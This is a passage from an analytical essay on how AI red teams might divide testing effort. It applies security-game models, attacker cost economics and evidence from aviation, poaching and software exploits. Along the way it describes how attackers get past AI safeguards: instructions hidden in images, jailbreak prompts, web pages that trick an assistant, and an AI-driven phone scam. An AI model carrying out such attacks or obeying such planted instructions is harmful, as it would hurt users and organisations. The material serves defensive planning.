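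In the first field test, rangers in that park visited two areas that the program rated as hotspots but that patrols had seldom visited. After that went well, they visited 27 areas, some rated high threat and some low. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019) reports further tests in Uganda and Cambodia, in which the forecasts separated high-threat from low-threat areas well. Rangers found signs of poaching in 38 map squares of one Ugandan park and removed over 1,000 snares from a Cambodian sanctuary in a single month. The comparison between high-threat and low-threat areas is better evidence for the program than the snare count, because we don't know how many snares ordinary patrols would have found.

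All of this is based on the snares rangers found, and they find snares mainly where they look. Suppose poachers set 100 snares in each of two valleys. Rangers patrol the first often and find 60, but they rarely visit the second and find 10. Their records make the first valley look six times as dangerous. If they plan patrols using a program trained on those records, they return to the first valley and find more snares there, which makes the next forecast even more lopsided.

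*AI for Social Impact* names this as a fault of the early version, which did not account for rangers missing snares. The newer version estimates how uncertain each forecast is and uses that estimate when planning routes. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* reports that this raised the detection of poaching by 30% on average. But no calculation can fully make up for missing patrols, so someone still has to visit some areas that look safe or that nobody has checked, as the rangers did in these tests. An AI company that searches its logs only for known kinds of abuse has the same problem.

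The patrols tested whether the forecasts showed where poachers were, but not where they would go next. If a ranger removes snares from one valley and the poacher moves to another, the forecasts can be right every month while the park loses just as many animals. *AI for Social Impact* leaves the interaction between the forecasts and the game-theoretic patrol model to future work.

### Hijackers after metal detectors

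Aviation provides better evidence of substitution. In January 1973, US airports began screening all passengers with metal detectors. In 1993, Walter Enders and Todd Sandler published an analysis of quarterly counts of transnational terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. They modeled several kinds of attack together, so they could detect a rise in one kind after a fall in another.

Hijackings fell after airports installed metal detectors, but other kinds of hostage-taking rose. A government that judged the detectors by hijackings alone would have overestimated how much they helped. Similarly, after the United States fortified its embassies, attacks on the buildings fell but assassinations of officials outside them rose.

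We can't tell from the counts whether the same people switched from one kind of attack to the other. The detectors were also not the only change, because Cuba agreed in February 1973 to prosecute or return hijackers, which must have made hijacking less attractive to people who wanted to go there. Still, the study found a shift towards less protected targets in two quite different settings, which is harder to explain by coincidence than a shift in one.

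### Most software weaknesses go unused

Software security offers much larger numbers. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System publishes daily estimates of the probability that each publicly known vulnerability will be exploited in the next 30 days. According to FIRST, the association of security teams that runs it, only 2% to 7% of published vulnerabilities are ever seen in real attacks. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps a stricter list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. At the end of 2025, the list had fewer than 1,500 entries, about half a percent of the more than 300,000 vulnerabilities published. This share is lower partly because the agency adds a vulnerability only if there is reliable evidence of exploitation and something users can do about it.

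Like the figures for the snares, these include only what someone noticed. A criminal who attacks a million computers will almost certainly set off a sensor, but an intelligence service that uses a weakness against three chosen victims may not. The true share of published weaknesses that attackers use must therefore be higher. But even if it were twice the upper figure, 86% would still go unused. The undercount is a bigger problem for anyone worried about a few skilled attackers, because their choices are the most likely to be missing.

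Luca Allodi, Fabio Massacci and Julian Williams explain the neglect with what they call the work-averse attacker model. An attacker has to do a lot of work to turn a vulnerability into a reliable attack before he reaches his first victim. Once he has a method that works against a given version of a program, a second one adds few new victims. Suppose his old method works on 70 of every 100 computers. A new one would work on 80, but he can already reach 65 of those. He would have to do all the work of developing it to reach 15 more computers in every 100.

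From this, the three researchers predicted that attackers who target large numbers of computers would mostly use one vulnerability per software version, prefer vulnerabilities that are easy to exploit, and be slow to adopt new ones. They compared the predictions with data on about two million attack signatures and found that all three held. The simple payoff formula doesn't predict the third pattern unless the analyst accounts for the tools an attacker has already bought or built. Attackers may therefore be slow to switch to another vulnerability. An attacker has no reason to develop a new attack while the old one still finds enough victims, but he has a reason once a repair reaches most of them.

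### Research attacks and real attacks on AI

For years, research on attacking machine-learning systems paid little attention to such costs. Much of it concerned images altered so slightly that a person would see no difference but a program would misclassify them. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to make changes undetectable. They could not find a compelling example, although well over fifty recent papers had studied defences under roughly that rule.

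Their best-known example is the stop sign. Researchers had shown that specially designed stickers could make an image classifier misread one, and had presented this as a danger to self-driving cars. But someone who wants to cause a crash can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. The car's designers need to deal with missing signs anyway, since the wind blows some over.

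The real attackers that Gilmer and colleagues did find weren't trying to be subtle. People who illegally stream boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen to get past copyright filters, and their viewers don't mind. Spammers make images from scratch to get advertisements past filters. In both cases, the attacker needs to keep the content usable, but nobody compares the result with an original. Gilmer and colleagues call their scenarios sketches and did not count attacks, so their paper is better evidence that the research assumed the wrong constraints than of how often each attack happens.

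Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, measured part of the mismatch by surveying 271 people who worked with AI in industry. They asked what outsiders could see or change in the respondents' systems and what inputs they could send, then compared the answers with what published attacks required.

Some attacks trick a finished model with a manipulated input. Only 4.1% of the survey's respondents gave outsiders enough access for attacks of this kind that require seeing inside the model, while 34.6% gave enough for those that work from the outside. Poisoning attacks corrupt the data used to train a model. Of 16 papers on poisoning in an earlier review, 13 assumed that the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the data, but fewer than 11% of respondents took that share of their data from public sources, where an outsider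 might tamper with it.

The results on repeated attempts are less damaging to the research than they first look. Eight of eleven published outside attacks needed between 100 and 1,000 queries to the model, but only 4.8% of respondents had set a limit in that range. Many allowed fewer than 100 queries or none. However, an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system that allows more, and about 24% of respondents allowed more than 1,000 or set no limit.

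The survey measures which attacks were possible in 2023, not which ones attackers chose. About a quarter of the respondents skipped at least one of the main questions about access. Grosse and colleagues also left out people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT, where outside access is normal because anyone can send queries to a public chatbot.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argued in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies should not pay for models that resist manipulated inputs. Training such a model can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computing, and the model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. In their example, a normal model is right 95% of the time and 1% of its inputs are attacks. If all errors are equally harmful, a resistant model is worth having only if it is right at least 94.05% of the time, before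 counting the cost of training.

That threshold depends heavily on the harm an attack does. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, the same equation allows accuracy to fall to about 86%. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, as when a fraudster moves a loan abroad where no court can recover it. Their equation also assumes that the share of attacks stays the same whichever model the company uses, but a fraud detector known to be weak will attract more fraud. Critics of the bioterrorism assessment rejected the same assumption.

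### Microsoft's testers

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations that Microsoft's AI red team had carried out by October 2024. One of its eight lessons is that simple techniques often work as well as mathematical methods that search for the best possible input, and sometimes better. The mathematical methods need a lot of computing power and usually full access to the model, which most commercial products don't give. The team recommends trying simple techniques first because real attackers are more likely to use them.

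In one operation, a model that accepted both text and pictures usually refused a harmful request in writing, but often complied when the testers put the instructions in a picture. In another, the weak point was an out-of-date, non-AI component that processed video. A specially made file could have given an attacker access to internal systems, and a team that tested only the language model would have missed the problem. The developers updated the component and isolated it from the network.

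Bullwinkel and colleagues mostly describe what worked for employees trying to break their own company's products. They do not report how many attempts each method took or how often it succeeded, so a reader can't check how large the advantage of simple methods was. Their best evidence about real attackers comes from a study they cite of 100 web pages suspected of deliberately evading a program that detects phishing pages, which are fake pages that steal passwords. The pages' creators had cropped, covered or stretched company logos and had not used the optimisation methods from academic papers. Bullwinkel and colleagues also observe that handmade prompts for getting round a model's safeguards circulate much more widely on internet forums than computer-generated ones.

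They think attackers had no reason to use sophisticated methods because the safeguards of most models were easy to get round. If that is right, simple attacks are popular partly because defences are weak. Once developers have blocked the simple methods, some attackers will give up and others will find the harder methods worthwhile. A testing team that has seen only simple attacks therefore can't assume that future attacks will also be simple.

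### Reported misuse and falling costs

Companies that run AI models can also see how people misuse them. In January 2025, Google's threat intelligence group reported that state-backed hackers were using its Gemini models mostly for research, translation and fixing code. Those who tried to get around the safeguards tended to copy prompts that were already public. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted over 40 networks since February 2024, and that these networks were mostly using AI to speed up familiar methods. Scams, propaganda and help with writing malicious code recur in these reports.

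Anthropic reported more ambitious cases the same year. In August 2025, it described a criminal who used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money from them. Another criminal sold ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay, and seemed unable to build it without the model's help. In November, Anthropic described an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work. The group broke into only a few of the targets and relied mainly on widely available hacking tools.

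These reports probably make attackers look less skilled than they are, because clumsy users are easier to catch. A company can't see what people do with a rival's model, or with one they run on their own computers. It also decides which cases to publish, and it may prefer those that show its detection working. The reports are good evidence that a kind of misuse occurs, but poor evidence of how common it is, and they contain very little information about attacks that nobody has caught.

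A more serious difficulty is that attackers' past choices depended on how much work each attack took at the time. The work-averse attacker ignores most vulnerabilities because he has to do so much work before he can use one. If AI does that work for him, many more become worth exploiting. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that models completed apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks about half the time, up from about a tenth in early 2024. During 2025 it also tested the first model that could complete tasks meant for people with more than ten years' experience. Test tasks are easier than real break-ins, where the attacker has to find a target and someone may be watching. But a model that can't do the whole job can still save an attacker work by helping with the slowest part.

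Microsoft's team built one example of cheaper crime from parts anyone could get. The testers got a language model to play a scammer, then connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech programs so that it could hold a conversation with a victim. They showed that such a system could be built, but not how many people it would fool or how much it would earn. Telephone fraud used to require a person for every call, but with a system like this, a fraudster could place calls for roughly the price of the computing.

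A few changes of this kind can reverse a forecast. In the earlier example, criminals ignored stealing the developer's model because its payoff was −12. If AI doubled the chance of success to 40% and halved the cost to 10, the payoff would rise to 0.4 × 40 − 10 = 6. That is more than the 5 they expect from data theft, so stealing the model would become their best response. The developer could not have foreseen this from the record of earlier attacks, because until then no criminal had found stealing the model worth trying.

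## Why the model concentrates testing on likely, cheap and severe attacks

The way a testing team divides its time affects which attack a criminal will choose, so the team cannot base its plan only on a prediction of that choice. A Stackelberg security game models the two decisions together. The defender first commits to a plan for spreading limited protection over a list of targets, and an attacker who has seen the plan then chooses one.

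Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009), in *Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games*, give each target four payoffs. The attacker and the defender each have one payoff for an attack on the target when it is covered and one for when it is not. In their example, the attacker gains 30 and the defender loses 20 if the target is uncovered, while the attacker loses 10 and the defender gains 5 if it is covered. If a guard is there 75% of the time, the attacker expects 0.25 × 30 − 0.75 × 10 = 0. Guarding a target that isn't attacked doesn't change either side's payoff. The attacker in their model has to attack something, so an analyst interested in deterrence has to add "no attack" as an option worth 0.

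In the example of the AI assistant, the targets are the three attacks. A fully covered attack never works, so the attacker loses what he spent on it. The defender's payoffs require another set of invented numbers for the harm that a successful attack does to users and other people: 20 for data theft, 5 for scam text and 500 for theft of the model.

| Attack | Worth to the attacker, uncovered | Worth to the attacker, fully covered | Expected harm to others, uncovered | Expected harm to others, fully covered |
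|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: data theft | 5 | −1 | 12 | 0 |
| B: scam text | 4.3 | −0.5 | 4 | 0 |
| C: theft of the model | −12 | −20 | 100 | 0 |

### Spending half a unit of coverage

Suppose the team has 0.5 units of coverage to spend, enough to halve the success rate of one attack or to cut two of them by a quarter each. Kiekintveld and colleagues give a procedure for dividing it, which they call ORIGAMI:

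1. Rank the attacks by what they are worth to the attacker when nothing is covered.
2. Cover the most attractive attack until it is worth only as much as the second.
3. Cover both, keeping them equal, until they are worth only as much as the third. Then add the third, and so on down the list.
4. Stop when the budget runs out, or when one of these attacks is fully covered and its value can't fall any further.

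The coverage $x$ that brings an attack down to a value $v$ is

$$x = \frac{U_u - v}{U_u - U_c}$$

where $U_u$ and $U_c$ are what the attack is worth to the attacker uncovered and fully covered.

| Step | Coverage of A | Coverage of B | Coverage of C | Value of A | Value of B | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4.3 | 0.5 |
| Cover A until it matches B | 0.117 | 0 | 0 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 0.383 |
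| Cover both until the budget is gone | 0.287 | 0.213 | 0 | 3.28 | 3.28 | 0 |

In the last step, B gets more of the remaining coverage than A. One full unit of coverage would lower the value of A by 6 but the value of B by only 4.8, so B needs more coverage to fall by the same amount.

No other split of the half unit leaves the attacker with less. If the team put everything into A, he would switch to B and expect 4.3. If it moved 0.05 from B to A, he would again choose B and expect about 3.5. Testing C would be a waste at any budget, since he doesn't want to attempt it anyway. With 1.73 units, the team could make both A and B worth nothing to him, and he would not attack even if C were untested.

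The calculation assumes that an hour of work gives the same coverage of every attack, which is unlikely. If covering scam text took twice as much work, its share of the budget would rise from 0.21 to 0.27. A team that sets aside hard problems to fix easy ones is doing the opposite of what the model implies, at least for attacks that criminals would otherwise choose.

### What likelihood, cost and severity each do

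The next table changes the inputs of one attack at a time and repeats the procedure.

| Change | Coverage of A | Coverage of B | Coverage of C | Attacker's best payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.287 | 0.213 | 0 | 3.28 |
| B succeeds 90% of the time instead of 80% | 0.246 | 0.254 | 0 | 3.53 |
| C costs 10 instead of 20 | 0.287 | 0.213 | 0 | 3.28 |
| C costs 4 instead of 20 | 0.257 | 0.175 | 0.068 | 3.46 |
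| C costs 10 and succeeds twice as often | 0.222 | 0.132 | 0.146 | 3.67 |
| A does ten times as much harm to others | 0.287 | 0.213 | 0 | 3.28 |

An attack that is more likely to succeed gets more coverage. The team doesn't enter how likely someone is to attempt it, because the calculation produces that figure. Cost works as a threshold. Halving the cost of stealing the model doesn't change the plan, because the theft still loses money. The plan includes theft only when its cost falls below about 4.7, because it is then worth more to the attacker than the 3.28 available elsewhere.

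The last row reflects the fact that ORIGAMI does not use the size of the defender's losses. It requires only that covering the attacked target makes the defender better off and the attacker worse off.

The defender's losses matter once A and B are equally attractive to the attacker. The expected harm is 8.6 if he picks A and 3.1 if he picks B. Kiekintveld and colleagues assume that he breaks the tie in the defender's favour. She can make this optimistic assumption hold by moving a little coverage from B to A, which makes B slightly better for him and keeps the expected harm at about 3.1. In effect, the developer is steering criminals away from private files and towards scams, and the victims of the scams might object.

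For an attacker who is after money, the chance of success, the gain and the cost determine which attacks get tested at all. Severity only determines which of the leading attacks gets the last bit of testing effort. Model theft does 25 times as much harm as data theft, but it gets no coverage, and it would get none even if it did a million times as much.

Severity matters far more if the attacker wants the harm itself. If he values the damage from a stolen model at the full 500, the theft is worth 0.2 × 500 − 20 = 80 to him. The procedure then assigns the whole half unit to C, which is still worth 30 to him afterwards. Planners usually assume that terrorists want the harm itself, so in homeland security the severe attacks are mostly the attractive ones too. An AI developer whose main adversaries are fraudsters can't assume this overlap.

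Severity also matters more when attackers choose imperfectly. Under quantal response with $\lambda = 1$, attackers divide almost evenly between two tied attacks, so a little extra coverage no longer determines which one they choose, and the expected harm is about 5.7. Putting the entire half unit into testing for data theft lowers the expected harm to 4.1, because most attackers then choose scam text and those who still try data theft succeed half as often as before testing began.

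### Airports, flights and ports

Los Angeles airport was a small problem for these methods, with roughly 800 ways to assign dog teams to terminals. US airlines operated about 29,000 flights a day when Kiekintveld and colleagues wrote, and the Federal Air Marshal Service places armed officers on a fraction of them. There are 17 trillion ways to assign ten marshals to even 100 flights, too many to list. Kiekintveld and colleagues therefore calculate a probability of coverage for each flight, then construct a roster that matches those probabilities. The roster has to be physically possible, so a marshal's return flight must leave after he lands. The service's scheduler, IRIS, is built on this kind of model.

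The U.S. Coast Guard's *Resource Allocation Modeling Through Game Theory* (2012) explains that people who schedule boat patrols fall into patterns of times, routes and activities, which an adversary can observe and evade. At the time, the Coast Guard was responsible for 361 ports and was testing a scheduler called PROTECT in New York. PROTECT assumes that attackers follow quantal response, which means they don't always choose the best target.

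von Winterfeldt, Rose and colleagues (2022), in *Centers of Excellence Landscape III*, summarise estimates of what these systems were worth.

| System | User | Cost | Median estimate of net benefit | Benefit per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | Air marshals | $1.8 million | $529.8 million | $304 |
| PROTECT | Coast Guard | $0.7 million | $35.5 million | $51 |
| ARMOR | Los Angeles airport | $1.1 million | $29.0 million | $28 |

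Maya (2019), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis of Tools, Technologies, and Knowledge Products (TTKPs)*, attributes most of ARMOR's estimated annual benefit of $3.18 million to lower staffing. The airport had used four teams for checkpoints and patrols, and with ARMOR it used two, which saved about $3.03 million a year in pay, or 95% of the total. The rest came from extra seizures of drugs and weapons, and the estimate doesn't include the value of any prevented attacks.

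Maya's slides class this as a cost saving at the same level of risk. The calculation assumes that two randomised teams protect an airport as well as four predictable ones, and a sceptic would want to know whether they do. If they don't, part of the $29 million saving comes from having less security.

The slides class PROTECT differently, as an increase in security at the same cost, so its benefit has to include an estimate of how much safer the ports became. Farrow and von Winterfeldt (2020), in *Retrospective Benefit–Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies*, warn that data in this field are sparse and that estimates of security benefits are very uncertain. A little direct evidence comes from PROTECT's developers, who reported in 2012 that Coast Guard staff who played attackers in Boston found the patrols a better deterrent after the change. This is informed opinion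 rather than a count of attacks, but attacks are so rare that a count would take decades to show anything.

The estimates also come from CREATE, a research centre at the University of Southern California that had itself produced ARMOR and PROTECT, so it was evaluating its own work. Its analysts found that benefits exceeded costs in all 25 homeland security projects they studied. Coast Guard staff had picked the group that included ARMOR and PROTECT partly because those projects were likely to reach use and have a large effect, and Maya notes that the selection was not representative. The deployments show that large agencies can run security games for years and find them useful for making schedules, but they are weak evidence that the games reduce attacks.

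### Coding and medicine as targets

Kim and colleagues apply security games to AI evaluation by treating whole domains, such as coding, medicine and law, as the targets. They use the game to set how much reviewing each domain gets, and the reviewers then attack the model with whatever techniques suit that domain. The reviewers may be human experts or weaker language models, which cost less but miss different things. In a longer version of the proposal, Kim and colleagues would also randomise the assignments so that nobody can learn which domains will go unreviewed.

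They offer no experiments or numerical examples, so some invented numbers may help. Suppose a model gets 10% of coding questions wrong, with each error doing 2 units of harm, and 1% of medical questions wrong, with each error doing 30 units. The expected harm is then 0.2 units per coding question and 0.3 per medical question. Suppose also that 95% of users' questions are about code, and that the evaluators again have half a unit of coverage.

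If failures arise only in ordinary use, the evaluators should put all their testing into coding, which makes the expected harm 0.11 per question. But an attacker looking for a weak spot could then target medicine, where the expected harm is 0.3. The security game's solution against such an attacker is to allocate 0.4 to medicine and 0.1 to coding, which brings the expected harm down to 0.18 in both.

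Kim and colleagues let the adversary represent either an attacker of this sort or uncertainty about where the failures are, but the example shows that the two are not interchangeable. If no attacker exists, the game's plan exposes ordinary users to 0.18 units of harm per question instead of 0.11, over 60% more. Evaluators who plan for an attacker when failures arise by chance are protecting against a bad surprise, and they should know how much extra harm to ordinary users they are accepting in return.

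Kim and colleagues cite the deployments in airports and ports, which they say saved the US government over $100 million, as a reason for optimism. Savings on patrols are poor evidence that the method would find dangerous failures in a language model. The paper is more convincing about what is still missing. Kim and colleagues want the payoffs to reflect the worst outcomes rather than the average error, but don't yet know how to set them. They also lack a common way to compare a doctor's review with an automated test. There is also no natural list of the tasks people give to a language model, whereas an airport has a fixed number of terminals.

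### Threat profiles and expensive steps

Some of the missing numbers could come from computer security, where red teams already describe their adversaries in detail. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red teams should copy them. A security team typically picks a particular kind of attacker, writes down the attacker's goals, resources and usual methods, and then tries to act as that attacker would. The written description gives rough estimates of the attacker's gain and cost, and a rough list of attacks.

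According to Sinha and colleagues, AI testers rarely do this. Their evidence is an earlier review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. None of the AI papers reported planning before an operation or searching the surrounding software for weaknesses, and none of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component. These papers may not reflect what company teams do in private, but the gap fits the complaint that AI researchers study attacks nobody needs. Sinha and colleagues repeat the criticism that researchers who study jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules, often don't ask whether the attacker could find the same material with a web search. If he could, a perfect defence against the jailbreak would delay him only by the time it takes to search.

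They advise writing an explicit threat model, building profiles of attackers from intelligence reports and system logs, updating them often, and weighing an attack's risk against how likely someone is to use it. This is close to the ranking by likelihood and severity that the game theorists criticise. Frequent updates would partly fix the problem, since defenders would learn from new logs that attackers had moved to other attacks. But they would learn this only after the first victims had been hit, whereas the game is meant to predict the move.

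Sinha and colleagues also point out that many weaknesses of AI models have no known fix, which affects how much testing the game-theoretic model recommends. Suppose that no amount of work can push the coverage of data theft above 0.2. Data theft then stays worth 3.8 to the attacker, and the team needs only about 0.1 units on scam text to reduce its value to the same level. The team should leave the other 0.2 units unspent, because using them on scam text would shift attackers to data theft and raise the expected harm from 3.6 to 9.6. In practice, a team would use that time for other work. Sinha and colleagues recommend surrounding a weak model with other safeguards that make attacks more expensive, and the developer could also give the assistant access to fewer private files, so that there is less to steal.

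The security game also leaves out the damage that repairs can do, such as the extra mistakes that attack-resistant models make on ordinary inputs. In *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021) calculate that if all mistakes are equally bad, one image classifier is better left undefended unless at least 17% of its inputs are attacks.

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a framework for evaluating AI's potential to help with cyberattacks. Its researchers reviewed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and derived seven typical attack chains, which are the sequences of steps from choosing a victim to achieving the attacker's goal. They then directed testing at the steps that have traditionally been slow, difficult or expensive for attackers.

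The cost threshold in the security game shows why this makes sense. Suppose the cost of 20 for stealing the developer's model consists of 1 for studying the company, 13 for finding a way in, 5 for staying hidden and 1 for copying the files. An AI that does the first and last steps at no cost lowers the total to 18, and nobody's plans change. An AI that instead cuts the cost of finding a way in from 13 to 1 lowers the total to 8, and the theft just breaks even for the attacker. If it also cuts the cost of staying hidden from 5 to 1, the total falls to 4, and the theft becomes one of the attacks that deserve coverage. A test of how well the AI copies files would not detect either of these last two reductions.

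The framework therefore gives some warning of attacks that aren't yet worth carrying out, which a record of past attacks cannot do. However, its seven chains come from cases that Google's analysts noticed. An AI might also make possible a chain that skips the resource-intensive step, which would make a test of that step irrelevant.

### Guiding an automated attacker

Besides guiding the choice of which attacks to test, game theory may help a tester decide what to do next during an attack. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tried this with a program in which a language model carries out penetration tests, or authorised break-ins that look for weaknesses.

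As the program works, a second process turns its log into an attack graph, a map of the points an intruder can reach and the routes between them. It then solves a game on this map in which the intruder is already inside, moving along a route towards his goal, and the defender must choose which points to inspect without knowing where he is. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own plan. The language model then receives a short summary of the result as advice.

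The researchers tested this on Shellshock, a software flaw from 2014. Over 44 runs, the success rate was 20.0% without the advice and 42.9% with it, and the cost per success fell from $0.32 to $0.12. In contests where programs attacked and defended at the same time, a team whose attacker and defender shared one map won 52.4% of its games against an unguided team, which won 28.6%.

These results are promising but limited. With only 44 runs, the difference in success rate is only a few break-ins and could easily be luck. The paper also gives conflicting figures, stating in another passage that guidance made success 3.21 times as likely and cut costs by 96%. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the program. Comparing guided with unguided runs also can't show whether the equilibrium helped or whether the language model benefited from a summary of what it had done so far.

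Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' method of estimating an attack's difficulty may be the most useful idea for setting priorities. They had no probabilities of success for their maps, so they calculated a score from the number of messages, the amount of text and the money the program used to reach each point. A testing team could estimate an attacker's costs this way instead of guessing. The score would be most accurate for criminals who use similar AI tools, and less accurate for a fraudster who phones an employee and asks for the password.

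Nobody has yet reported a trial comparing the harm that followed when one AI testing team used a security game to divide its time and another used its ordinary judgement.

### Where the plan breaks down

Until someone runs such a trial, the case for the method depends on its inputs, most of which are guesses. Small errors can matter a great deal because the plan leaves the attacker almost indifferent between A and B. Suppose data theft brings in 11 instead of the 10 the developer assumed. It is then worth 3.7 to the attacker under her plan, so he chooses it over scam text. This 10% error nearly triples the expected harm, from 3.1 to 8.6.

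She can protect against this with a small change, if she thinks of it. Moving another 0.04 units from scam text to data theft keeps him on scams even if the gain is 11, and raises the expected harm only from 3.1 to 3.3. She could also allow for any gain up to 14, the top of the range she earlier thought plausible, at an expected harm of 3.7. A sensible team would not use the plan that looks best on paper, because it is fragile.

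Mistakes about who the attackers are do more harm. If one attacker in ten works for a state that values the stolen model at 150, that attacker will try to steal the model, which has no coverage, and the average expected harm will be 12.8 per attacker. If the team put a third of a unit on model theft (C), a state that wants only the model would give up, because the theft would no longer be worthwhile. That leaves only a sixth of a unit for data theft and scam text together, yet the average harm falls to 3.5. The advice to put nothing on C was correct only for a developer certain that all her attackers were ordinary criminals.

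The security game assumes that the attacker knows how much coverage each attack has, so publishing those figures does no damage, but revealing which versions of an attack the team tried can help him. Data theft, for example, is a family of attacks, with thousands of ways to word and hide the instructions. If the team's repairs block 29% of the versions that used to work, an attacker who knows which ones the team tried can pick one that it didn't, which reduces the coverage against him to zero. An attacker without that knowledge can try several versions. If his attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of three works falls from 94% before the repairs to 81% after them. The repairs therefore reduce his chance of success by 13%, compared with 29% if he tries only once.

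Kim and colleagues describe the same weakness in the checking of training data, where labelers can learn which examples the company tends to recheck. They therefore recommend random or varied checks. For a testing team, this would mean changing the versions it tries between releases and keeping some secret. These changes do little against an attacker with unlimited attempts.

The procedure also covers only the attacks on the developer's list, and the better it covers them, the more likely an attacker is to choose one she left out. Suppose she forgot an attack in which a web page tricks the assistant into installing harmful software, and that this attack is worth 4.5 to a criminal. Her plan lowers his payoff from data theft or scam text to 3.28, so he chooses the forgotten attack instead. The plan has reduced his payoff only from 5 to 4.5, but she believes it is 3.28.

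Combinations of attacks are especially easy to forget, and Kim and colleagues say it is unclear how to represent them as targets. Suppose the private files a criminal steals in attack A sometimes contain an employee's password, which lowers the cost of stealing the model (attack C) to 4. If every successful data theft produced such a password, starting with A and continuing to C would be worth about 5 to him even with the team's coverage in place, as much as data theft alone was worth before the team did any work. The expected harm would be about 51 instead of 3.1.

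## Testing as a race to find weaknesses first

A developer can use a security game to divide a fixed amount of testing among several attacks, but not to decide how much testing to buy. That decision depends on what another week of work costs and how much harm it prevents. Economists studied this trade-off in computer security long before anyone applied it to AI.

### What protection is worth

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) models a firm that can spend money to make attacks on its data less likely to succeed. Each extra dollar helps less than the one before, so the firm should stop when another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss. For two families of curves linking spending to risk, the paper shows that the best amount never exceeds about 37% of the loss the firm would expect if it spent nothing extra.

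The business school where Gordon and Loeb were professors presented their 37% limit on security spending as a general finding in *Gordon-Loeb Model for Investing in Information Security* (2007). But in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed curves for how spending reduces risk that satisfy all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions and justify spending almost 50%. With one technical condition slightly relaxed, the figure can approach 100%. A firm therefore can't rely on the 37% limit unless it knows how quickly spending reduces its own risk.

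Gordon and Loeb also hold the probability of an attack constant, whatever the firm does. In *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, Ebel and Mitra (2022) instead let the attacker decide how many times to try. In one of their examples, a break-in costs the defender 10 and brings the attacker 10. With no defence spending, each attempt succeeds 75% of the time, and spending $z$ on defence cuts that to $0.75/(z+1)$.

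A defender who expects exactly one attempt should spend 1.7, which lowers the success rate to 27% and the total cost (spending plus expected loss) to 4.5. But if an attempt costs the attacker only 1, he will make three or four, raising the chance of a break-in to 69% and the total cost to 8.6. The defender does better to spend 6.9, because an attempt then succeeds less than 10% of the time and is no longer worth its cost to the attacker. Ebel and Mitra call this amount the price of deterrence. It is 92% of the expected loss from a single attempt, far above Gordon and Loeb's limit.

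### The race

Majumdar and Chavan's preprint also models an attacker who responds to the defence, but it separates finding a weakness before a breach from repairing the damage afterwards. Testers and an attacker search for the same weakness. If the testers find it first, they fix it and there is no breach, but if the attacker does, he exploits it until the defender repairs the breach.

The testers find the weakness at an average rate of $m$ per month, and the defender repairs breaches at a rate of $\mu$ per month, so a breach lasts $1/\mu$ months on average. (The choice of months is arbitrary.) The attacker sees both rates and then decides how hard to search. If he searches at rate $x$, his chance of winning the race is $x/(x+m)$. Let $v$ be his gain per month of access, $c$ the cost of a unit of effort, and $r$ the search rate he gets from that unit. His payoff is

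$$\frac{v}{\mu}\cdot\frac{x}{x+m}-\frac{c}{r}\,x$$

Searching slightly faster raises his expected gain by $\frac{v}{\mu}\cdot\frac{m}{(x+m)^2}$ per unit of $x$ and his cost by $c/r$. He keeps increasing $x$ until the two are equal, which gives

$$(x+m)^2=\frac{\theta m}{\mu},\qquad \theta=\frac{vr}{c}$$

The number $\theta$ is the value of access multiplied by the productivity of his search and divided by its cost. If $m\mu\ge\theta$, even the first bit of searching costs more than it brings in, so he doesn't search at all. Otherwise, the chance of a breach is $1-m/(x+m)$, and substituting for $x+m$ gives

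$$\text{chance of a breach}=1-\sqrt{\frac{m\mu}{\theta}}$$

The next table uses $\theta=4$ and $\mu=1$. Its last column shows what would happen if the attacker ignored the defence and always searched at rate 1.

| Testers' rate $m$ | Attacker's search rate | Chance of a breach | Chance if he always searched at rate 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 65% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.83 | 29% | 33% |
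| 4 | 0 | 0% | 20% |

As testing improves from 0.5 to 1, the attacker searches harder to keep up. Above 1, he searches less, and at 4 he gives up. Ebel and Mitra found the same rise and fall in their model and compared it to an arms race. A company that judged its testing by the number of attempted attacks could conclude that testing was making things worse, even though breaches were becoming less likely.

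Faster repair discourages the attacker too, because he has less time to profit from a breach. Doubling $\mu$ instead of $m$ also lowers the chance of a breach from 50% to 29%, and it halves the length of each breach.

### When deterrence costs more than it saves

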